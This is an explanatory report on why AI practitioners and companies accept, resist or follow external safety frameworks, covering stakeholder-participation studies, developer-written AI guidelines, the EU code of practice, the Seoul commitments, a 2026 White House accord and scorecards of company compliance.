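Outside guidance often tells AI teams to involve the people their systems will affect. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) compared this advice with practice by analysing 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, surveying 130 AI practitioners and interviewing ten of them. The most common reasons in the guidance for involving affected people were to give them more power over decisions and to understand the setting in which a system will operate. Each reason appeared in documents from 26 of the 29 organisations.

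Practitioners' most common reason for involving people was to understand their needs, which 58% chose. Interviewees explained that this helped them make products that customers would buy. Only 11% of practitioners wanted to give affected people a say. While 28% said their system affected the general public, only 4% involved the public in its development. Teams tended to consult outsiders late, when they had something to show. None of the ten interviewees had worked with users or other affected people to decide what a system should be for.

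The survey did not establish whether the practitioners had read the guidance. Teams that had never heard of it would give the same answers as teams that had rejected it, so the gap between guidance and practice does not measure disagreement.

One likely cause, based on the interviews, is that practitioners had at least some buy-in but lacked the power to act on it. Eight of the ten interviewed said that what they learned from outsiders could conflict with their employer's commercial interests. One had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group but found that managers cared mainly about bad publicity. Nearly half wished their managers would give more priority to involving a wider range of people.

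Legal requirements may influence teams that persuasion has failed to move. Only 28% of the survey respondents said they involved people to meet legal requirements, but those who did ranked it, on average, as their second most important reason. An engineer can cite a binding rule to a commercially minded manager, who has to take it seriously.

### When everyone supports the cause

Commercial pressure cannot explain every failure, because ethical concerns also get lost in projects whose staff are committed to a social purpose. Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed 14 people who develop, study or oversee AI systems for fighting human trafficking. They found four points at which a concern could disappear:

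- Nobody notices it. One participant, who worked on investigations, had little to say when asked whether indicators based on nationality could lead to racial profiling.
- Something else outweighs it. Another investigator put finding victims ahead of privacy.
- The person who notices it cannot act. A researcher developing a tool to assess the risk of forced labour wanted to spend time with its future users, but the fellowship did not provide the resources or contacts.
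- It does not last in the finished system. One participant developed a way of assessing vulnerability that put more weight on protecting people, but it saw little use.

More persuasion would help with at most the first two of these. The researcher who lacked resources already wanted to do the right thing. Other participants passed responsibility to others. One developer thought ethics was a matter for whoever applies the technology, although the developer's own choices limit what that person can do with it.

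Some concerns did make it into the design. The makers of a chatbot for people who may be victims of exploitation assumed that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder, so they required no account, added a quick-exit button, and reset each session after two hours of inactivity. These features can protect users even if the staff forget the principle behind them.

Participants who could act on their concerns tended to have time, a clear mandate, or experience in more than one profession. A member of one team credited its fieldwork to the "luxury of time" at a research institute. But Do-Ngoc and Carmel relied on participants' accounts and did not watch anyone build or use a system. They also did not interview survivors, the people the safeguards were meant to protect, so they could not check whether the safeguards worked for them.

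### Guidelines made from developers' own answers

Guidelines may fit the work better if they start from practitioners' own experience. Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues (2026), in *What Should I Do?*, took this approach to guidelines on using AI in software development. Several of the researchers worked at Microsoft, where they collected the original answers. They proceeded in four steps:

1. In 2025 they invited 8,000 Microsoft developers to a survey, and 860 gave usable answers about where they wanted AI to play the biggest role in their work and what they did not want it to handle.
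2. The researchers turned these answers into 105 guidelines for particular tasks, then combined them into 35 broader ones.
3. Twelve experienced developers and five researchers from outside the team reviewed the wording.
4. A year after the first survey, 258 other developers at Microsoft, its subsidiary GitHub and the drug company Pfizer rated the guidelines that applied to their kind of work.

Developers rated the 35 guidelines as clearly worded 92% of the time and relevant to their work 91% of the time, and said they wanted to adopt them 89% of the time. One guideline is that developers should have AI make changes in pieces small enough for a person to review. Another is that AI must not certify the quality of its own work.

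These figures show strong buy-in among respondents, but they don't measure whether respondents follow the guidelines. Choudhuri and colleagues concede that some developers may have endorsed guidelines they would not keep up in their daily work. To measure adherence to the rule about small changes, researchers could sample changes from the companies' records and count how many a person could reasonably review.

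The ratings may also overstate buy-in. The percentages for relevance and adoption leave out "Unsure" answers. Only 8.3% of the Microsoft developers invited to the second survey responded, and across all the companies the researchers discarded 123 of the 406 responses, which rated no guidelines. Developers who disliked the idea of the guidelines may have been among those who did not respond or gave up.

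Developers often described the guidelines as practices they were already working towards. This is unsurprising, since the guidelines came from developers with similar jobs, but some of them may therefore require little change. The study also had no comparison group that rated guidelines written by outsiders, so it cannot show that developers liked these guidelines because they came from peers.

The averages hide a difference between advice on how to use AI and rules that restrict it.

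| Kind of work | Wanted to adopt advice on using AI | Wanted to adopt limits or bans on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 88% to 98% | 84% |
| Design and planning | 79% to 95% | 71% to 84% |
| Quality and risk | 90% to 94% | 79% to 83% |
| Infrastructure and operations | 94% to 97% | 84% to 86% |
| Communication, learning and mentoring | 62% to 94% | 61% |

In four of the five kinds of work, every restriction was less popular than every piece of advice on using AI. The restrictions still had majority support, and the comparison is rough because they cover different tasks from the advice. Doctors also raise different objections when a guideline requires them to stop doing something. Many AI safety guidelines require engineers to restrain their work, for example by delaying a release, so engineers may be less willing to accept them than the 89% average suggests.

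### Keeping up with fast development

An engineer can believe in a guideline but be unable to follow it at her team's pace. Many of the guidelines in the Microsoft study require a person to review AI output, but AI can write code faster than people can read it. One developer in the study warned that "humans are not going to be able to keep up".

Suppose a team can properly review 50 changes a day and receives 40. It can fully follow a rule that someone must review every change. If AI tools raise the number of changes to 100 a day, the team can properly review at most half of them, however strongly it supports the rule. It would have to hire reviewers, accept fewer changes or replace the rule. Some developers already have a second AI model check the first one's work, though Choudhuri and colleagues consider it an open question whether this will be enough.

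Guidelines also have to stay relevant as the tools change. Choudhuri and colleagues deliberately waited a year before testing theirs, and the high ratings suggest that the guidelines were still current. They probably lasted partly because they are general, but general rules leave more to interpretation. For example, one guideline lets AI automate routine messages but requires a person to approve "consequential" ones, and each team has to decide which messages are consequential.

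An external body therefore has to weigh wording that lasts against wording that engineers can apply without guessing. A ban on untrusted software libraries could stand for years, while a list of approved libraries would be clearer but might be out of date within months. The body could publish both and update only the list. Gao and colleagues similarly recommend a checklist of specific actions for each stage of development, which its authors would keep revising.

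Teams can also build a guideline into their tools. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest turning their guidelines into instructions that AI coding agents load automatically, though they have not tested whether this improves the work. One developer wanted a firmer control, software that blocks a change until a person approves it. Such a block applies even to engineers who dislike the rule, but they could approve a change without reading it, as with the surgical checklist.

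### Finding out why teams do not keep records

One way to choose a remedy is to ask who should do what differently, and what is stopping them. In an invented example, a respected non-profit wants machine-learning teams at medium-sized AI firms to keep audit trails, which are records of how a team built a system, detailed enough for an outsider to check. An audit trail might state where the training data came from, whether the team had permission to use it, and who the product could harm.

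The non-profit interviews the teams and sorts its findings into ability, surroundings and motivation. These findings are also imaginary, so they are not evidence about real firms.

| Type of obstacle | What the imaginary teams say | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | They know of audit trails in other industries but have never kept one for machine learning. | Training, with a completed example from a similar firm |
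| Surroundings | Customers supply much of the data, so detailed records might breach privacy rules. | A template that privacy lawyers have checked, which records the source of the data without copying it |
| Surroundings | They release new versions so quickly that they ignore extra paperwork. | Software that fills in part of the record automatically, and staff time for the rest |
| Motivation | Some think that small firms already face too much regulation. | Public support from firms they admire, and evidence that good records help to attract staff |

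A talk on the importance of audit trails would not help a team that already wants them but fears breaking privacy law. A prize for the best audit trail might motivate only the firms that expect to win. The non-profit cannot fine anyone, so it would have to leave penalties to a regulator.

It should then test its choice on a small scale, for example by offering the template and the software to ten firms chosen at random from 20 volunteers and counting how many releases at each firm have a complete audit trail. It should also compare some of the records with the firms' own systems, since a rushed team could write a plausible history just before an audit. Even an accurate record will prevent harm only if somebody reads it and can make the firm fix the problems it shows.

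## Why do AI companies accept or refuse external frameworks?

AI companies mostly give legal and commercial reasons for accepting or refusing an external framework. Several that signed the European Union's code of practice said it matched what they already did, while Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty. None of these companies complained in their statements that the evidence behind the code was weak or that its authors were biased. But companies write such statements with regulators and customers in mind, so they may leave out some of their real reasons.

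### Three frameworks and their authors

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a policy on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The policy had to set out what level of risk would be intolerable and how the company would keep its models below it. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

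The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary but helps companies comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. They have to test for severe risks such as help with biological weapons, protect their models from theft, bring in outside evaluators in most cases, and report serious incidents.

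The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one page long. President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. As IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes, it has four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, including in cybersecurity and biology, and keep them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
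3. An external auditor or evaluator assesses the safeguards.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this.

| | Seoul commitments | EU code | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Issued by the British and South Korean governments | 13 independent experts | Reportedly Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive |
| Consultation | No public drafts | Three public drafts, about 1,000 participants | A draft that went to other executives |
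| Legal force | None | Voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act | None |
| Signatories | 16 companies at first | 21 companies in full and one in part (September 2026) | Six companies |

Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, but nobody can enforce it in court. It had no timetable until 3 December 2026, when administration officials met the six companies. CNA (2026) reported the dates they set. By 31 December, each company was to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it would introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, it was to have minimum standards for those controls in place and would "aim to have" its board committee meet.

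### Frameworks and company policies

An external framework may require a company to have a safety policy but let the company decide much of the content. Under the Seoul commitments, each company chose its own limits on risk. A cautious company and a reckless one could therefore both keep their promise to publish a policy, even if the two policies were very different.

Some of these policies are older than the frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, before the Seoul summit. When Anthropic announced it would sign the EU code, it wrote that the safety frameworks the code requires "build upon" its own policy. OpenAI has since added a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices match legal requirements such as the code, according to OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026).

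This overlap makes it harder to tell why a company accepts a framework. If much of the framework comes from the company's own policy, the company may sign because it has little to change, whatever it thinks of the authors or the evidence.

### How the EU drafted its code

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI, organised the drafting and appointed independent experts to write the text after an open call for candidates. European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists expertise, experience and independence among the selection criteria. The experts included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist known for warning about extreme risks from AI.

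The drafting took about ten months:

- **September 2024:** Nearly 1,000 people attended an online opening meeting. The AI Office also presented early results from a consultation that had received almost 430 submissions, as the European Commission reported.
- **November 2024:** The experts published a first draft, which four working groups discussed the following week.
- **December 2024:** A second draft took account of comments on the first, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024).
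- **March 2025:** A third draft appeared, with written comments due by the 30th.
- **July 2025:** The final code came out, about two months later than the Commission had planned.

AI companies had more access than most participants. The Commission invited them to special workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups. The workshops followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Other participants received only high-level minutes. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, complained in 2025 that this gave large technology companies an unfair advantage.

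The companies could comment on the text, but the experts decided what it said. The companies' role was closer to commenting on a draft medical guideline than to sitting on the panel that writes it, although they could also argue their case to the experts in person.

The consultation seems to have changed the code in ways that companies liked. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google thanked the EU for the chance to comment and wrote that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals than the first. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that Microsoft would probably sign and welcomed the AI Office's "direct engagement" with industry, in remarks that the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre reposted.

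Neither statement shows that consultation was decisive. Google and Microsoft might have signed an earlier draft anyway to avoid trouble with regulators. Meta, as a provider of AI models, was also entitled to attend the workshops, but it refused to sign. Consultation can improve a framework without winning over everyone consulted, especially when a company objects to having the framework at all.

### Why companies signed

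The European Commission offered companies a practical benefit for signing the EU code of practice. Signatories can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the code, and the AI Office will focus on checking that they follow it. The Commission's *General FAQ* warns that companies that don't sign may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories were also expected to face smaller fines.

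Fines under the Act can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026). A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion. If signing the code makes that fine two percentage points less likely, it saves the company €30 million on average, so signing could be worthwhile even if every executive thought the code was useless.

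Signing was also fairly low-risk at first. The AI Office promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith if they needed time to put all the measures in place, and a company can withdraw its signature at any time. A taskforce chaired by the AI Office lets signatories discuss how to apply the code.

In their announcements, the companies said more about their own interests and values than about these legal benefits. Anthropic praised the code for supporting transparency, safety and accountability, and for being flexible enough to change with the technology. In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, OpenAI said that EU countries were among its largest markets and that the code reinforced its existing safety measures. It also used the announcement to promote data centres and other projects in Europe.

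Google signed the code with less enthusiasm. It worried that the Act and the code could slow the development of AI in Europe, particularly through departures from copyright law, slower approvals and requirements that might expose trade secrets. Its decision resembles that of the paediatricians who adopted the hepatitis B recommendation without agreeing with it, although Google objected only to parts of the code.

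Most of the large signatories of the European Commission's AI code have stayed. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 companies on the first list. In September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. At least one smaller company, Accexible, was no longer listed. It may have closed, stopped offering a model that the code covers, or withdrawn because it disliked the code.

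### Why Meta refused and xAI signed one chapter

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports his objections that the code "introduces a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contains measures that go far beyond the AI Act. He also said the code would hold back advanced AI in Europe and the European companies that wanted to build on it. According to TipRanks, he cited in support a letter in which 44 large European businesses, including Airbus and Siemens, had asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock".

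Meta, which complained about legal uncertainty, and the Commission, which offered the code as a way to reduce it, could both be right. Signing makes it clearer how a company can show that it obeys the Act, but it also commits the company to the code's own measures. If some of those measures go beyond the Act, a signatory takes on duties it could otherwise avoid. Kaplan didn't say which measures he meant, so it is hard to judge how strong his objection was.

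Although Meta refused to sign the code, it still has to show that it complies with the Act, and the Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their own measures with those in the code. The law firm Paul, Weiss advised that developers might want to use the code as a reference, partly because it was unclear whether regulators would treat it as a baseline in future investigations. Meta may therefore end up following much of the code anyway.

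xAI's decision is more revealing, because the company accepted one part of the code and rejected others. It said that it supported AI safety and would sign the safety chapter. But it called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach, according to Shah (2025), in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. The Commission still lists xAI only for the safety chapter, so xAI has to show in other ways that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright.

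Compliance costs are a more likely explanation for this split than general distrust of the EU. xAI had already promised in Seoul to publish a policy on severe risks, so the safety chapter may have required little extra work. The copyright chapter could affect which data a company uses to train its models, and changing that might be expensive. Distrust of the EU cannot easily explain why xAI treated the chapters differently, since all three came out of the same process. The chapters did have separate authors, but xAI complained about the content rather than the people who wrote it.

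### Whether weak evidence puts companies off

In one American survey, most doctors said the number of weak recommendations in medical guidelines was a barrier to following them. AI companies had at least as much reason to raise this objection to the EU code, because there is very little evidence that its safety measures reduce harm. The Commission describes the measures as "state-of-the-art practices", which means leading companies use them, not that anyone has tested how well they work.

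The evidence also varies from one measure to another:

- **Protecting models from theft** relies largely on ordinary computer security, which other industries have used for decades. It is less clear whether it would stop a determined foreign government.
- **Testing for dangerous abilities** can reveal a problem before release. But it prevents harm only if the test covers the right danger and the company acts on the result.
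- **Outside evaluation** has mixed support from other fields. The reformed audits in Gujarat were more honest, but compulsory certification had no detectable effect on American chemical companies' emissions.
- **Oversight by a board committee**, which the White House Accord requires, has hardly any direct evidence behind it. The closest parallel is the involvement of chief executives in the nuclear industry's institute, and its effect is hard to separate from that of regulation.

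An external body could use the exception for catastrophes in GRADE, the medical rating system, to strongly recommend against releasing a model that might help someone build a biological weapon. But it couldn't use the exception to show that a particular test or committee would make the model safe.

Anthropic came closest to discussing the evidence. It acknowledged that the industry was "still developing best practices" for assessing the risks the code covers, but used this to argue for keeping the rules flexible rather than for refusing them. Google, Meta and xAI did not mention the quality of the evidence in their objections.

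Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, had publicly dismissed fears that AI would threaten humanity. Kaplan could have argued that the safety chapter dealt with imaginary dangers, but he objected on legal grounds instead. A company that criticised the evidence would also invite questions about its own safety policy, since such policies often rely on similar tests. Companies may have raised doubts in the private workshops, where outsiders could not find out who had voiced them.

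The companies' statements are only weak evidence that they don't care how good the evidence behind a framework seems to be. Doctors in the American survey responded to a list of possible barriers that included weak recommendations. Nobody gave AI companies such a list, and the executives who wrote the announcements may have different doubts from the engineers who run the tests.

### Suspicion of funders and rivals

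Suspicion of the people behind AI safety rules is common in American politics, and some of it concerns philanthropic money. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, was paying for fellows in Congress and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute. Critics feared the fellows would steer officials towards speculative future dangers and rules that favoured the largest AI companies. They also pointed out that Open Philanthropy's main backer, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy replied that Horizon was a separate organisation.

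David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made a similar charge against Anthropic itself in October 2025. He wrote on X that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that Anthropic was frightening officials into passing state laws that would hurt start-ups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company preferred a national standard and that the California safety law it had supported exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

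The exemption is a good answer to the claim that the law would crush start-ups, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had no commercial motive. A company with a large safety team could still gain from a rule that forced its big competitors to build one. Sacks had his own interests, since he was a venture capitalist. Neither side's motives determine whether the law was good.

When Elon Musk sued OpenAI over its plans to move away from its original non-profit structure, the company's lawyers used the case to demand documents from several non-profits that had criticised it, including Encode and the Midas Project. OpenAI suspected that Musk might be funding or directing its critics. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that Musk did not fund the group and accused OpenAI of intimidation, because it had also asked for Encode's messages about the California law. Jason Kwon,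 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that it was reasonable to ask who was behind Encode because the group had filed a brief in support of Musk's case. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, publicly criticised his employer's conduct.

Bertuzzi reported that the US government accused the European Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. The accusation concerns pressure from the Commission, not bias among the 13 experts. If it is true, the signatures are even weaker evidence of buy-in.

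There is no evidence that any of these suspicions changed a company's decision to adopt an external framework. Politico's critics and Sacks were mainly concerned with American policy, not a voluntary code. OpenAI announced that it would sign the EU code months before the dispute over the subpoenas became public, and it was still listed as a signatory in September 2026. The US government's accusation did not stop Amazon, Google or Microsoft from signing. Meta may have liked the accusation, but Kaplan's complaints were about the code's content.

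Suspicion could still have effects that are hard to see. It might make politicians less willing to pass a law, or lead engineers to ignore advice from a non-profit whose funders they distrust. Researchers could test the effect on engineers by showing them the same guideline under different authors' names, much as Kesselheim and colleagues did with the funders of drug trials.

### A framework that a rival wrote

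The White House Accord is a better test of whether companies care who wrote a framework. It reportedly began at a state dinner for China's president, where Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to their conversation. They discussed concerns about AI regulation, and Zuckerberg then spoke to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). Zuckerberg sent a draft to other executives, and Huang helped win their support.

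These accounts rely on unnamed sources, and Meta declined to comment to Politico. But several sources confirmed the story to two news organisations (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text.

| Company | Seoul commitments | EU code | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
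| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| xAI | Signed | Safety chapter only | Signed |
| Meta | Signed | Refused | Signed |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Attended the meeting, did not sign |
| Amazon | Signed | Signed | Attended the meeting, did not sign |

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed a text that the chief executive of Meta, a competitor, had reportedly drafted. Either they didn't mind who wrote it or other considerations mattered more. They also gave up very little by signing, because the text was a single unenforceable page. A company might accept such a text from a rival but strongly oppose a detailed code written by the same rival.

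A dislike of binding duties seems to explain Meta's record better than a dislike of outside authors. Meta accepted an accord that its own chief executive had reportedly drafted and refused a framework written by independent experts. Pride of authorship could explain this, but the two documents also differ in length, legal force and subject. The accord does not cover copyright, and Meta risks no fine if it breaks its promises. Meta also signed the Seoul commitments, which governments issued and which carried no penalties either.

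Microsoft and Amazon did the opposite, signing the EU code but not the accord. They may have distrusted Meta, had doubts about the wording, or lacked time to consult their lawyers. The accord was not legally binding, but that was not enough to persuade them to sign.

### What companies stand to gain

Legal certainty is the best-documented reason for signing the EU code, because the Commission set out the benefits in advance. It can't explain the accord, since the companies faced no American law that signing would help them obey. They were more likely motivated by the prospect of regulation. Zuckerberg and Johnson had reportedly been talking about regulation when the idea came up, and the text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". By signing, companies could influence a future law or try to show that Congress doesn't need to pass one. Basu (2026), in *Trump's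 AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

A company that delays a model for extra tests may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't, so it has a reason to prefer rules that everyone accepts. Zuckerberg described the accord as something "the whole industry could come to". But it doesn't bind companies that didn't sign it, including two of the largest AI companies.

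Customers may matter too. The accord's signatories wrote that their controls would give customers confidence in the technology, and OpenAI emphasised its many European subscribers and business users. A bank or hospital that builds a service on another company's model needs to know how it works, partly to meet its own legal duties. Still, neither OpenAI nor the accord's signatories gave evidence that customers had demanded a signature or left a company that refused to sign. Meta evidently thought it did not need to sign.

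Companies also change their stated position on who should write safety frameworks to suit the occasion. In June 2026, OpenAI's Chris Lehane welcomed an order from Trump on reviewing advanced models, saying that safety frameworks should come from "democratic institutions", with technical expertise and broad input (Fortune, 2026). Less than four months later, OpenAI signed an accord that a competitor had reportedly drafted and circulated among executives. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI sees the accord as a stopgap, but it still signed a text produced without the broad consultation it had said it preferred.

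Legal and commercial incentives explain the pattern of signatures better than trust in the authors or confidence in the evidence does. But this conclusion rests on a few companies and three very different frameworks.

### Proposals for an industry standards body

Some companies want a permanent body to set and run safety tests. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before release.

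FINRA, a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers, has much more power than most trade associations. Firms that sell investments to the public generally have to belong to it, it can fine or expel them, and a government agency supervises it. An AI body with these powers would be far harder to ignore than the accord. If companies could leave the body whenever they disliked a result, it would be more like the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme.

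Other proposals differ over who should do the checking. Amodei wants outside evaluators to have "employee-like access" to AI companies so they can verify whether the companies keep their commitments. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives that would require companies to bring such evaluators into their development work. Musk has suggested that rival companies, including three or four leading Chinese ones, test one another's models before release.

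Musk's plan would avoid relying on auditors who want to please a paying client. But a company could gain by exaggerating the faults in a competitor's model or by delaying its release. The plan would also require companies to show unreleased products to their rivals. Google objected to parts of the EU code because they might expose trade secrets, so it would probably want strict limits on what a competitor could see.

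Testing alone may not change much. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluation could become "a checkbox exercise" without common measurement standards, a way to report failures to others and rules that force companies to fix the problems found.

A standards body would also make suspicion of rivals matter more than it has so far. If three large companies wrote the tests and a smaller competitor had to pass them before releasing a model, the competitor could reasonably ask whether the tests measured danger or favoured the companies that designed them. Independent experts could write the tests instead, as they did for the EU code, but the large companies might then be less willing to take part.

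## Do AI companies do what the external frameworks they accepted require?

As far as outsiders can tell, AI companies do only part of what the external frameworks they accepted require. They have published evidence for about half of what they promised the White House in 2023. Most of the safety policies they wrote after the Seoul summit are so vague that it is hard to say what would count as breaking them. Several leading companies have also weakened their most demanding promise, to stop if they could not make a model safe. Researchers have mostly scored what companies publish, so there is much less evidence about what companies do.

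### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and labelling AI-generated images. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 items and scored each company one or zero on each, using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024.

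The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. They averaged 23%. (The paper's abstract gives 17%, apparently because it counts Palantir as zero, while the detailed results give Palantir full marks.) The average was 34% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws and 35% for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

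The best result, 92% for labelling AI-generated images and audio, is inflated because companies that make no such content, including Anthropic, automatically got all four points. The eight companies that do make it averaged 84%.

The researchers worked at Brown, Harvard and Stanford universities. Rishi Bommasani, who had a Stanford fellowship, also worked on the EU code of practice, which the paper describes as unrelated. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 76% of the time, then settled the rest with their colleagues. The team attributes much of the disagreement to the commitments' wording, such as companies' promise to work on "protecting children" without saying how.

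The scores don't show whether signing changed what companies do. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were a better fit for the first group's existing business. Every company earned the point for reporting what its model can do, which also helps advertise the model. To measure the effect of signing, researchers would need scores from before July 2023 and from companies that never signed. King and Lenox had comparable data for the chemical industry.

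### What earns a point

One item in the scoring covered the companies' promise of a "robust" programme for detecting insiders who might steal or leak a model. To earn the point, a company had to have published evidence of such a programme. Anthropic earned it because its safety policy mentioned one, but Amazon did not because the researchers found nothing specific to Nova, its main family of models.

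Another item required companies to limit access to model weights to staff who need it. In its policy, Anthropic described tools for managing access but did not specifically say that these tools restricted access to the weights, so it got no point.

A company would therefore score zero for an excellent programme it kept secret, but could earn a point by mentioning a poor one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish information, and a company may have good reason to keep its security arrangements secret. But at least one company earned each of the security points, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

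The average of 53% therefore does not measure adherence. The Australian record study also missed care that nobody had written down. Its researchers had an estimate of how much this mattered, but nobody has such an estimate for AI companies.

The researchers also scored generously at times, giving credit for a helpful step even when a company's other conduct worked against it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

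Some companies have published their own, more flattering accounts of how they kept the commitments. Meta said that publishing details of its models met the commitment to share information. Wang and colleagues disagreed because they counted only information beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its scheme for paying outsiders who find security flaws but did not say whether it covered the company's AI systems, so Salesforce got no point.

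### The policies that followed Seoul

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies that had signed the Seoul commitments. SaferAI, the non-profit where the work was done, had helped to write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

The assessment used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A policy scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the subject and 100% if its treatment of the subject was exemplary. The median company scored 18% overall, and scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic).

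The criteria are deliberately stricter than the Seoul commitments, which let each company set its own limits on risk, so these low scores do not mean that the companies broke their promises. A company could publish a thin policy, follow it perfectly and still score 10%.

More worryingly, outsiders often could not tell whether a company was following its policy. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and they often used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

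Companies could score higher using only existing practices. A policy that combined the best existing treatment of each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them. Companies can copy long-established governance practices from other industries.

A few failures are clear because the companies had made specific promises. Six companies that signed in Seoul, including Mistral AI and Inflection AI, had not published the policy they had promised when Stelling and colleagues did their assessment. xAI had committed to sharing test results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them. xAI's draft policy had also set specific limits on dangerous abilities, and Grok 4's hacking skills exceeded them. xAI left those limits out of the final policy, which it published a month after releasing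 the model.

The Midas Project, a non-profit, graded all 16 original signatories at the February 2025 deadline. None got better than a B-, and six got an F, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns for stronger control of AI and organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In 2021 it received a very large donation from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. For the latest edition of the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The indicators cover much more than promises, including models' performance on safety tests and protection for whistleblowers.

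| Company | White House commitments | Seoul policy | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Mistral AI | Did not sign | No policy | F |

The columns measure different things, so Anthropic's 80% and 34% do not contradict each other. The 80% is the share of promised actions for which Anthropic had published evidence, and the 34% rates its written policy against an ideal. The index is the broadest of the three measures but the least useful for judging adherence. DeepSeek, for example, got an F but had never signed the Seoul commitments, so its grade does not show that it broke them.

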